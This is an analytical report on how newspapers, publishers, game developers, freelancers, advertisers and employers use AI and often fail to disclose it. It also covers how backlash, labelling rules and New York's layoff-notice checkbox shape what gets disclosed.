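For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The articles were published online by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. It cannot tell whether a reporter wrote a mixed article and AI polished it, or AI wrote it and an editor corrected it.

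Small newspapers used AI far more than large ones. Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation below 100,000, and in 1.7% at larger ones. Large newspapers may be holding back because they have more reputation to lose, or they may need AI less because they have more reporters.

Pangram flagged 4.6% of that summer's opinion articles at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and 0.7% of their other articles. Most of the opinion writers it has flagged since 2022 were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. Editors can't disclose a contributor's chatbot use if they don't know about it, which is the kind of nondisclosure Dye described.

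Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any statement about AI. Only seven authors had disclosed AI use, so 96.5% had not. They also report that 94.0% of the publishers disclosed nothing, but this figure seems to count policies, not notices on articles. It matches the 186 newspapers that had no public AI policy plus the two whose policies banned AI. The other 12 had policies allowing AI, and a newspaper could be in this group even if its flagged article carried no notice.

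If the sample's disclosure rate is typical, about 0.3% of all articles disclose AI use, while about 9% contain AI writing. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because each newspaper counts only once in the sample, however much AI it uses. Advance Publications, for example, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of those.

Readers have a practical reason to want these disclosures. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found invented or incorrect claims, such as fabricated quotations, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

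### How detector errors would change the figures

Pangram can flag text that a person wrote, which would make the 9.1% too high. Two of the audit's authors work for the company that makes the software, so outside checks matter. The rate of false flags on news articles was 0.001% in the company's own tests and 0.08% in an independent test. Russell and colleagues also ran the software on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five of them, or 0.10%.

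At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human-written, and the estimate would still round to 9.1%. But the older opinion articles came from three national newspapers, and the software might do worse on the stock phrases of a local sports report. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, the true share of articles with AI writing would be about 8.2%.

A detector can also miss AI text, which would make the estimate too low. If Pangram detected only 80% of the articles that contained AI writing, the true share would be about 11%.

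Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had flagged as AI. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would have flagged about 8.6% of it. The two programs would give similar totals but label many individual articles differently, which is a good reason to use such software for estimates and not to accuse a particular reporter.

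These errors barely affect the disclosure figures. If 20 of the 200 hand-checked articles were actually written by people, and none of those 20 carried a disclosure, the share with no disclosure among the remaining 180 would be 96.1%, compared with the reported 96.5%.

A more serious uncertainty is how many of these authors had anything that readers would expect them to disclose. About 43% of flagged articles were mixed, and some of their authors may have used AI only to tidy a few paragraphs. The audit also covers only one summer, so it measures the gap but doesn't show whether backlash widened it.

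### What publishing staff described

Most of the evidence on book publishing comes from staff. Publishers Weekly's *The Publishing Workshops Taking a Red Pen to AI* (2025) reports a survey in which 63% of respondents said their companies used AI in some way. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry at Portland State University, believes publishers use AI more than they admit.

In October 2026, WIRED published interviews with more than two dozen anonymous publishing workers. They described AI use at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette, three of the five largest American publishers. According to Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), the workers said the companies used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for emails to literary agents, publicity, back-cover copy and cover art, without telling the public or asking the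 authors.

| Publisher | What staff described | How the company answered |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Leaders bought Claude licences, then made staff "AI Champions" to find uses for them | No response |
| Simon & Schuster | A workshop recommended ChatGPT for emails to agents, and a contest offered $10,000 for the best use of AI | Staff have a limited number of approved tools and do not have to use them |
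| Hachette | Staff believed agents were right to suspect that editors wrote rejection letters with AI | It supports AI for operational purposes, but not for creative work or communication with authors and partners |

These accounts cannot show how much of the work AI does, and staff who dislike AI may have been more willing to talk. But Simon & Schuster and Hachette both acknowledged using AI tools, which confirms part of what staff said. Hachette's answer conflicts with its staff's account only on the rejection letters, and the two could both be true if editors were ignoring company policy.

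A second WIRED feature that month included staff from all five publishers. The A.V. Club's *Read This* recounts that one author found invented quotations in the marketing copy for their novel and felt that the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained. If the publisher knew that AI had written the copy, it was denying AI use, but the only evidence is one anonymous author's account.

Publishers have disclosed some of their AI use. Penguin Random House issued a statement about the internal ChatGPT tool it gave staff in April 2024. An essay on the literary site zonamotel, *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, quotes a clause from recent Knopf contracts that lets the publisher use authors' work with AI tools for tasks such as indexing and writing book club questions. A publisher can therefore tell its staff and authors about AI use without telling readers.

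Staff can also push a publisher to use less AI, because they see uses that customers don't. One Simon & Schuster employee told WIRED that the company had "rolled back some of the AI-pushing" after complaints at staff meetings. In October 2026, employees gathered signatures against software that analyses how they work. The chief executive replied that the company had explored the software but had not decided to use it. Neither response shows that Simon & Schuster stopped using any AI tool.

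### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

Publishers were under public pressure by then. KPBS (2025) reported that authors had asked publishers in an open letter to promise never to release books "created by machines". A petition supporting the letter gained more than 1,100 signatures within a day.

In March 2026, Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had self-published and Hachette's British arm had reissued in the autumn of 2025. Readers had complained about the prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), but Hachette acted only around the time the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use. Hachette said it had decided to cancel the book before the newspaper's article appeared (Somers, *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*, 2026).

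Hachette concluded after an investigation that AI had generated large parts of the novel, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. The publisher stopped selling the book in Britain and cancelled the American edition. Ballard denied using AI to write the book and, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), blamed an acquaintance who had edited it.

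Hachette removed AI writing that readers had noticed, while its staff described other AI use that readers could not see. This is what we would expect if visibility determines whether a firm stops using AI or hides it. It does not prove that Hachette acted cynically, because its distinction between creative and operational uses would justify both decisions. The cases also differ in who used the AI, and dropping one author's book probably cost Hachette far less than giving up its own tools would have.

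Noorda told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' AI use tend to reflect a publisher's market position more than an ethical principle. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman similarly said in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents were trying to work out how much AI assistance a book can have before "we could lose more money than we stand to make".

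Publishers weigh more than the loss of readers. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that an imprint of Macmillan lost a deal worth more than $2 million for Jerry Falade's debut crime novel after his agents withdrew their support over AI concerns. Falade says he used AI only for research and argues that the cancellation was racially motivated. Pearl (2026), in *As They Supposedly Battle AI Slop, Major Publishers Reportedly Cover Their Books in It*, quotes the trade publication Deadline's explanation that publishers and film companies may be unable to register the copyright in a work with certain AI elements. A publisher worried about this would avoid such a book even if readers didn't object to AI.

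### Steam's disclosure rule

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI use. Developers had to state whether they had used generative AI, describe how, and distinguish content they had made in advance from content that AI generates during play (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*). Steam shows the answers on the game's page, much as Kickstarter does for its projects.

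Developers complained that the label brought bad reviews even if they had used very little AI. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which runs a rival to Steam's store, said in 2025 that AI labels "make no sense" because AI will be involved in nearly all future game production. He considered them as arbitrary as a label naming the programming language. In January 2026, Steam's owner, Valve, narrowed the rule to AI content that reaches players and exempted tools that only help developers work. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) attributes this change to the backlash against the labels.

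Since then, a studio that uses AI only to organise its work has not had to disclose it. If the number of labels falls in 2026, the narrower rule could be the reason, even if studios use and hide as much AI as before.

Estimates of the share of new games that carried a label in 2025 range from about 10% to about 20%. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) cites the higher figure, from a July 2025 count by the firm Totally Human Media. Bazzaz and Cooper calculate 10.3% for the full year, but this is probably too low because their data contain only 5,970 labelled games, while they cite a total of more than 10,000 by February 2026.

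Developers' answers to a survey suggest wider use. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 games professionals, 36% said they used AI tools in their work. That included 30% of staff who make games at studios and 58% of those at publishers, support teams and marketing firms.

The 20% is a share of games and the 36% is a share of people, so the difference between them is not the disclosure gap. If each member of a three-person team had a 30% chance of using AI, independently of the others, about two-thirds of such teams would include at least one user. But some of those people may use AI only for emails or early ideas, which leave nothing in the finished game. Judging by the survey, many more games probably involve AI than carry a label, but it does not show how many developers broke the rule.

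Some players have looked for hidden AI use. Bazzaz and Cooper describe reviewers who compared a game's label with its pictures or searched archived copies of its store page for changes. One developer had disclosed AI only as a source of "creative references", and a player objected that characters had too few or too many fingers. Players can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people were barely better than chance at telling AI-made game levels from human-made ones.

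### How players review labelled games

Three studies from 2026 ask whether labels bring worse reviews, and none of them can isolate the label's effect.

Wiesinger and colleagues searched negative reviews for words associated with criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. This gap of about five points could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from −3 to 13 and only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to include. The word list also contained general insults such as "lazy" and "soulless", which may explain why the rate was so high for unlabelled games.

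Madanamootoo and Alla reused lists of games from that project and found that the median labelled game had 85.9% positive reviews, which Steam calls "Very Positive", so players were not rejecting every game with a label. The median for unlabelled games was 97.8%, but every game in that group scored above 80%, and they acknowledge that the group was unusually well liked. Their data also cover small games poorly, so games that players ignored may be missing. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to developers and therefore has an interest in the result.

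Bazzaz and Cooper analysed 508,192 reviews and found a less favourable response to games labelled as using AI. Players recommended these games in 68.4% of reviews, compared with 86.3% for games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which designers write rules that create levels or worlds. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for whether a game was free, whether it was unfinished and how long the reviewer had played.

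Yet only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mentioned AI. Only 49.5% of those reviews recommended the game, but leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Open criticism of AI therefore accounts for about one point of the 18-point gap. The rest could come from players who disliked the AI without mentioning it, or from labelled games being cheaper and weaker on average. Reviews can't show how the same game would fare with and without a label, which is what a developer deciding whether to hide AI needs to know.

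### Why people stay silent about AI

Fear of backlash is only one possible reason that AI use goes undisclosed in newspapers, books and games. Firms may also fear legal trouble, have no rule telling them what to disclose, or regard AI as an ordinary tool like a spellchecker. What would lead them to disclose depends on the reason. Those who fear backlash would probably start once their audience accepts AI, and those who lack a rule would probably do so when somebody asks.

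*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* is the most direct evidence because it is based on interviews in which 41 freelance workers were asked why they kept quiet about using AI. It identifies five practices.

| Practice | Workers | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose | 3 | AI is just a tool, or clients might undervalue the work |
| Disclose only if asked | 16 | There is no need to raise it unless the client does |
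| Decide case by case | 8 | It matters more on sensitive or competitive projects |
| Disclose with reassurance | 9 | AI only helped, and a person made the final decisions |
| Disclose everything at the start | 5 | Honesty and professionalism require it |

Most workers who didn't disclose their AI use were not afraid of how clients would react. In the surveys that followed, nearly two-thirds of workers thought clients could usually recognise AI work by sight, and some took a client's silence as consent. Clients were much less confident that they could tell. About 26% of clients expected workers to bring up AI use without being asked, but only 9% of workers said they would. Workers can therefore fail to disclose AI use that clients expect to hear about, even when they don't mean to hide it.

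When researchers showed workers real client policies, the workers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Many saw a ban as a reason to say nothing, because disclosure would confirm that they had broken it. But workers also said they would generally follow explicit policies as they understood them, which suggests that bans may lead some to use AI less. These were statements of intent, and someone tempted to break a client's rule might not admit it to a researcher.

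The worker whose remark gave the study its title reasoned much like the creators in Wu and colleagues' model. Hiding AI use was attractive partly because few clients strongly opposed AI, which made the risk of losing a contract or having to refund a client seem small compared with the time saved.

A lack of norms is the explanation that best fits the newspaper audit, since 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public AI policy. But the audit contains no evidence about motives, and a newspaper might avoid writing a policy because it would have to admit to using AI. Two newspapers did ban AI. If Pangram was right about their articles, somebody used AI against the rules and had reason to hide it from the editor as well as from readers.

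Legal risk is most plausible as a reason for hiding AI use when the product is a book. A publisher that admits AI drew a cover may also be admitting that it cannot fully protect the picture from copying. The largest publishers also have to consider their May 2026 lawsuit against Meta, which alleges that the company infringed copyright to train AI. One author complained to WIRED that publishers take settlements from AI companies and then use AI themselves. A publisher might keep quiet to avoid that charge of hypocrisy, in which case legal risk and fear of backlash are hard to separate.

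A journalist for the New Statesman (2026) came closest to describing firms' fear of backlash. After the scandal over *Shy Girl*, the journalist contacted publishers and none would talk. The journalist's explanation was that "any admission would have led to even more blame," but the publishers didn't give this reason themselves.

Game developers have said publicly that labels bring bad reviews, so those who leave a label off have an obvious motive. Because Steam has a disclosure rule, a lack of norms is also a weaker excuse for them than for newspapers, although many disclosures made under the rule are vague. But the developers who complained about labels were not necessarily the ones who hid their AI use. In these studies, only a few of the freelancers said they hid AI use because they feared an audience's reaction, and they were worried about losing a client's trust or their next contract,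 not about a public boycott.

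## AI uses that firms withdrew and AI uses they kept in the open

Firms rarely explain why they hide an AI use, but a few have publicly explained why they gave one up. These cases are the best evidence that backlash leads to restraint, although each firm gave up less than the headlines suggested. Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*. Within the same year, a game studio stopped using AI for its early artwork, McDonald's took down a Christmas advertisement in the Netherlands, and Coca-Cola followed two years of AI-made holiday films with one that looked conventionally made.

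### Larian gives up AI for concept art

In December 2025, Swen Vincke, head of Larian Studios, told Bloomberg that his studio used generative AI. Larian made the game *Baldur's Gate 3* and is working on *Divinity*. According to PC Gamer, its developers used AI to explore ideas, fill out presentations, write placeholder text and develop concept art, the early pictures that artists make to decide how a game will look.

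Critics objected in particular to Larian's use of AI in developing concept art. Vincke first defended the studio, telling the games site IGN that it was hiring more concept artists and writers and would not replace its teams with AI, according to TweakTown's *Larian boss Swen Vincke responds to gen AI controversy*. In January 2026, while answering players' questions on Reddit, he said *Divinity* would contain no AI art and that Larian would "refrain from using genAI tools during concept art development", according to Windows Central. He still said that AI had not generated the actual concept art, but he wanted to leave no doubt about where the art came from. Other departments continued to experiment with AI.

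If Larian keeps its promise, this is real restraint, because the studio has changed how its artists work as well as what it tells players. Concept art guides the people who build a game, so few players would have known about the AI if Vincke hadn't mentioned it. Other studio heads could learn from his experience to stop using AI for concept art, or they could learn to avoid the subject in interviews, which they can do without changing how they make games.

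### McDonald's takes down a film

In December 2025, McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second Christmas advertisement made with generative AI. Viewers called it creepy, and the company removed it from YouTube on 9 December, three days after launch, describing the episode as "an important learning" (The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025)).

The company's explanation was about the film's tone, not its use of AI. McDonald's told the news agency AFP that the film was meant to show how stressful the holidays can be, but that many of its customers saw them as "the most wonderful time of the year" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). By that explanation, McDonald's would have to make its Christmas films more cheerful, but could still make them with AI. Viewers had complained about both the tone and the AI. One said the film had ruined their Christmas spirit,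 while another was glad the "AI slop" was gone. A gloomy film shot with actors might have annoyed the first viewer just as much.

Withdrawing the finished film didn't reduce AI use, since the production company, The Sweetshop Films, had already used AI to make it. The withdrawal would count as restraint only if McDonald's used less AI in its next advertisements. Melanie Bridge, who runs The Sweetshop Films, showed no sign of giving up the technology and defended it on LinkedIn as a way of "expanding the toolbox" without replacing craft.

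### Coca-Cola keeps going

Coca-Cola, by contrast, kept making AI advertisements and defended them openly after critics attacked the first one. That was a 2024 AI-made version of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 Christmas advertisement with the red trucks. A year later the company made two more versions and announced them in *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season* (2025), a press release with "AI-powered storytelling" in its headline. It named the two studios that made the films, published footage of the production process, and pointed out that human musicians had performed the music.

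Islam ElDessouky, a Coca-Cola marketing executive, told Food Dive that the company would "keep going at it" despite the criticism. He said the new film was one of the company's best-testing advertisements ever and that most people respond to the story without thinking about the technology behind it. Coca-Cola therefore seems to have believed that its audience was much more tolerant than its critics. In the model by Wu and colleagues, creators with tolerant audiences do best by disclosing. However, ElDessouky gave no test scores that outsiders could check, and viewers who enjoy a film without thinking about how it was made might still object to the AI if someone pointed it out.

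Online comments were less favourable. Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* gives figures from CARMA, a firm that monitors the media.

| Conversations about Coca-Cola | Before the 2025 films | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| Negative | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Neither | 44.8% | 57.8% |

Praise fell by more than half as a share of online comments about Coca-Cola, while the share of criticism barely changed. But if the films doubled the total number of comments, the number of hostile ones would have roughly doubled too. People who comment online choose to do so, and they may not represent people who buy drinks. The two measures could both be accurate, since most viewers may have been content while a smaller group was annoyed enough to comment.

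### Coca-Cola stops, or seems to

In November 2026, Coca-Cola released a new American holiday campaign, "Enjoy Joy", with films of families and friends celebrating. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, presented it as a change of direction after the backlash against the company's AI-generated ads. The Spanish trade publication Reason Why reported in *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) that the company had not used AI this time because the earlier films had a lukewarm public reception.

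Coca-Cola's own announcement, *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), describes the films, the truck tour and the Santa packaging without mentioning AI. A firm that had dropped AI to please its customers would have an obvious reason to tell them, though Coca-Cola may not have wanted to repudiate films it had praised a year earlier. A conventional film is also weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because Coca-Cola also ran one in 2025, alongside the AI versions.

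AI could have sped up some of the work behind the new campaign. In 2025, Coca-Cola praised AI for letting its teams quickly produce different versions of a film for different audiences. In 2026, it made "Enjoy Joy" in one version for the general American market and another for Hispanic viewers, each in three lengths. Editors can do this without AI, so the versions don't show whether Coca-Cola used it, and the company hasn't said.

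Another of the company's brands gives more reason for doubt. In August 2026, Fanta announced a Halloween campaign with new horror characters, developed with a studio called GRAiL. The announcement credited "new technology" and a "human-led creative process" but did not use the term AI. Yet Topaz Labs' *The Future of AI Filmmaking* (2025), an interview with the studio's founders, presents GRAiL as an example of an "AI-powered studio model". Foley (2026), in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*, attacked the campaign as AI-made.

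Coca-Cola put AI in a headline in November 2025, but nine months later it wrote about "technology" instead. That looks like renaming, though it was mild concealment at most, because the company named the studio and anyone could look it up. The wording may also have changed for a more ordinary reason, such as a different marketing team or a feeling that AI was no longer news. But Coca-Cola had just been through two winters of criticism, and its holiday campaign without visible AI came three months after the change in wording. A reader who knew only about the holiday films would have concluded that Coca-Cola was retreating from AI in its advertising.

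### The end of a use and the end of a visible use

The firms' statements can be compared with what an outsider could find out.

| Case | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Larian's concept art | Whether the finished game contains obvious AI art | Whether artists still try out ideas with AI |
| McDonald's Christmas film | Whether the film is still on the company's channel | How much AI goes into later advertisements |
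| Coca-Cola's 2026 holiday films | Whether the company promotes them as AI-made | Whether AI helped with planning, editing or extra versions |
| Fanta's Halloween films | Which studio worked on them | How much of the finished picture AI made |

In every row, an outsider can check what the audience sees but must rely on the firm's account of the rest. Steam's label would not show whether Larian kept its promise, because the rule now exempts tools that only help developers work. Larian's own artists would know if it did not, and because the promise was public, a disgruntled artist would have a better story to tell a journalist. That makes Larian's statement more credible than Coca-Cola's silence, since Coca-Cola has said nothing that an employee could contradict.

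Suppliers can also reveal a firm's AI use. GRAiL's founders talked about AI because it attracts clients, and Bridge defended her company's methods while McDonald's was distancing itself from the film. A studio that sells its skill with AI wants credit for the work, so a brand that moves its AI use to such a studio has less control over who hears about it. A brand that feared a backlash would presumably ask for a confidentiality agreement.

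These cases are still evidence against the strongest version of the concealment argument, in which firms never give up an AI use. Larian ended a use that it could have kept defending. Coca-Cola had the money and test scores to continue and had said it would, but a year later it publicized no AI use in its main American holiday films. But both firms' AI uses were already public, so the firms could no longer hide them and had to either stop or continue openly. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what firms do with AI uses that outsiders don't know about.

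### Why famous cases overstate restraint

A list of well-known reversals leaves out every firm that successfully hid its AI use. Suppose that 100 firms each make an advertisement with AI. Forty of them say so and face criticism, after which 20 withdraw the advertisement and 20 keep it. The other 60 hide the AI. Critics find out about six of these, and four withdraw. A journalist who collected every public case would have 46 firms, of which 24 had withdrawn, and might report that criticism works about half the time. But only 24 of the 100 firms withdrew their advertisement, and 54 are still running one that critics don't know was made with AI.

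The journalist's list also leaves out firms that decided against using AI. A firm that considers an AI advertisement, worries about the reaction and hires a film crew instead makes no news either. If another 60 firms had done this, 84 of the 160 firms would have shown restraint, about the same proportion as on the list, so the list would be right by accident. Public cases clearly exaggerate how often firms that already use AI give it up. Whether they exaggerate the total effect of backlash depends on how many firms were deterred from starting, and those firms are at least as hard to count as the ones that hide their use.

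The firms people remember are also a poor guide to what other firms will do, because press coverage put them under the most pressure to give way. Brayden King, who studied American boycotts reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005, found in 2008 that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of coverage. McDonald's mentioned the international coverage of its film when it explained the withdrawal. A regional furniture shop with a similar AI advertisement might get a dozen angry comments and leave it up.

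Four cases from advertising and games cannot establish a success rate. Measuring one would require listing AI campaigns before anyone knew which would attract criticism, then checking what each firm did a year later. The check would have to include how the firm made its next campaign, because taking down the old one is easy.

### Data centers, which nobody can hide

Firms can't hide data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, so these projects show what backlash does when concealment isn't an option. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 of them in the United States in 2025, according to a CNBC count cited by Axios. Residents can see whether a data center was built, so they can tell restraint from concealment without detection software or information from an employee.

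Even here, there is some secrecy at the start. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they announce a project, so residents may not learn which company is coming, or that any company is, until the plans are well advanced. After that, the developer defends the project openly. A firm that uses AI to write its advertisements can keep that use secret indefinitely.

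The count of 48 combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, and a delayed data center may still open. It also doesn't show how many projects went ahead without trouble. And it can miss projects that developers abandon while the officials are still bound to secrecy, since the public may never hear of them.

Campaigns against data centers mainly oppose construction, not the use of AI. Neighbours worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and many would object just as much to a warehouse that ran all night. Someone can oppose a data center and still use a chatbot. If a council refuses permission, the developer may build in the next county, and the firms that rent its computers need not use less AI in the meantime.

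## What official data show about AI adoption and job cuts

Outsiders usually learn that AI contributed to a company's job cuts only if the company says so. A company may have reason to give different accounts to different people, because investors may welcome the news that AI is replacing staff, while customers, employees and politicians may resent it. Two sources on what employers report seem to contradict each other. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers about automation on an official layoff form, and a private firm counts the reasons that employers give in public.

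### New York's empty box

Federal and state laws known as WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) require American employers to notify the authorities before large layoffs. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to collect more information in these notices. Maurer (2025) warned in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* that AI-related layoffs would be hard to identify. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), the state's notice form now has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers who tick it must name the technology.

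In the first year, no New York employer ticked the box to report layoffs related to AI. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counts more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). There were still no ticked boxes when National Law Review reported on the notices in May 2026.

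In December, Giella wrote in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" the change. This claim may only repeat the spring count, so it is weak evidence about notices from the second half of 2026.

New York publishes the reason each employer gives for job cuts. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges layoffs in New York* (2026) lists two notices from that law firm, which the state posted on 30 November. They cover the closure of two Manhattan sites with 888 workers, and both give the reason as "Other". Nothing in the notices suggests that AI was involved, but they show that an employer can file one without giving a specific reason.

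### The national count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Giella, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

The table compares these figures with some for shorter periods. The shorter-period figures come from Blake's *List of companies laying off employees in December* (2026), Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), CME Group (2026) and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

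| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | About 1,171,000 | 5% |
| November 2025 alone | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| May 2026 alone | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | About 692,000 | 21% |

More than a quarter of the job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 were announced in May. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, called August to October "three quiet months", but AI was again a common reason for cuts in November. The monthly figures vary so much that the total probably depends on a few very large announcements. Technology companies made many of the early ones, but Challenger said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products.

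Job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose to 2.6 times their 2025 level, while total announced cuts fell by about 41%. AI may have replaced more workers while other causes of layoffs faded. Employers may also have started citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway. According to Human Resources Director, the count records the reasons employers give and does not measure what drove each cut, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

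### Whether the two figures conflict

Comparing New York's zero with the 142,393 exaggerates the contrast because the two figures cover different periods. Most of the New York notices date from 2025, when employers nationwide attributed only about 5% of announced cuts to AI. At that share, notices citing AI would have covered about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers in New York. Two or three large layoffs could reach that total, since the larger of Weil's two notices covered 731 people.

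The number of employers matters more than the number of jobs, because each employer decides whether to tick the box. If 5% of employers would name AI and each decides independently, about eight of the 162 would be expected to tick the box, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 4,000. But if a few large employers account for most of the cuts attributed to AI, the share of employers naming it could be nearer 1%, and the chance of no ticks would be about 20%. Challenger's published totals count jobs, not employers, so they don't show which share is closer.

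If the box stayed empty throughout 2026, chance would be a less likely explanation, because the AI share of announced job cuts was about four times as high that year.

Many of the national cuts also happened outside New York, and others were too small to require a notice there. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), a layoff counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at the site. A company with 1,000 people in a Manhattan office could therefore lay off 200 of them and stay below both thresholds. If it announced those cuts and blamed AI, they could appear in Challenger's count but not in the state's.

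A company that leaves jobs unfilled when people resign also files no layoff notice. A greeting-card publisher could replace its whole art department with an image generator this way over five years, and New York's layoff data would not show it.

### Why an employer might not tick the box

Some employers may fear a backlash if they attribute layoffs to AI. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs an HR technology company, told Bloomberg that doing so carries "real reputational risk", as quoted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). New York publishes employers' reasons, so a journalist or a union could find out which employers ticked the box for AI.

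But fear of the public does not explain the contrast well. Far more people hear about a big company's layoff announcement than read the state's list of notices, so an employer worried about public anger would keep AI out of the announcement first. Yet employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 announced cuts in 2026. Fear of backlash could better explain why some employers mention AI in neither place, but neither count of AI-related cuts includes those employers.

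Legal caution is a better explanation, because it applies specifically to the form. National Law Review notes that New York changed the form without amending the law behind it, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer, though employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. Employers may also be unsure what counts as "technological innovation or automation", and whether to report it if it was only one of several causes of a layoff.

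A publisher whose sales have fallen by a tenth might buy an image generator and lay off 30 of its 60 illustrators. Without the generator it would have laid off ten, and without the fall in sales perhaps nobody. The publisher could truthfully give economic conditions as the reason and believe it had answered the question. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

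A bill in New York would give employers a stronger reason to avoid naming AI as the cause of job cuts. Under the proposed automation displacement protection act, according to National Law Review, workers who lose their jobs largely because of AI would get a 90-day transition period with continued work, pay or retraining. Deliberate violations could cost the employer up to $10,000 a day. An employer that cut jobs because of AI but blamed falling sales would avoid these duties unless someone proved the real cause. It would then be hiding its AI use to save money, even if its customers didn't care whether it used AI.

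### AI as an explanation for investors

Investors may prefer to hear that a company is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient, not because demand for its products is weak. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* reports that executives and investors are generally bullish about what AI can do for profits, but that what is known about how many workers it replaces is largely anecdotal and speculative. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, and such claims are hard to check.

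The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that some people now ask whether "AI washing" in layoff announcements hides poor planning or organisational problems. Its lawyer David Shargel warned of serious consequences if financial regulators think a company has misled its shareholders. Companies take a legal risk if they falsely blame AI for layoffs when addressing investors, and also if they leave AI off a state form. They are probably more willing to risk misleading investors when the claim is vague, since they can call almost any reorganisation a preparation for AI.

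Even if a company blamed AI when it announced a layoff but left the box empty for that same layoff, we couldn't tell which of the two was misleading.

| Main cause of the layoff | Announcement that blames AI | Form that does not mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI took over the work | Accurate | Concealment |
| Sales fell | AI washing | Accurate |

The mismatch between the announcement and the form could mean that the firm concealed AI's role on the form, or that it exaggerated that role in the announcement, which is called AI washing. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the work itself, such as whether AI now does what the dismissed staff used to do. The remaining employees are a good source of that evidence because, as Shargel points out, they tend to know how much AI their employer uses. Shargel adds that they may distrust an employer that blames AI when they have not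 seen it enter their own work.

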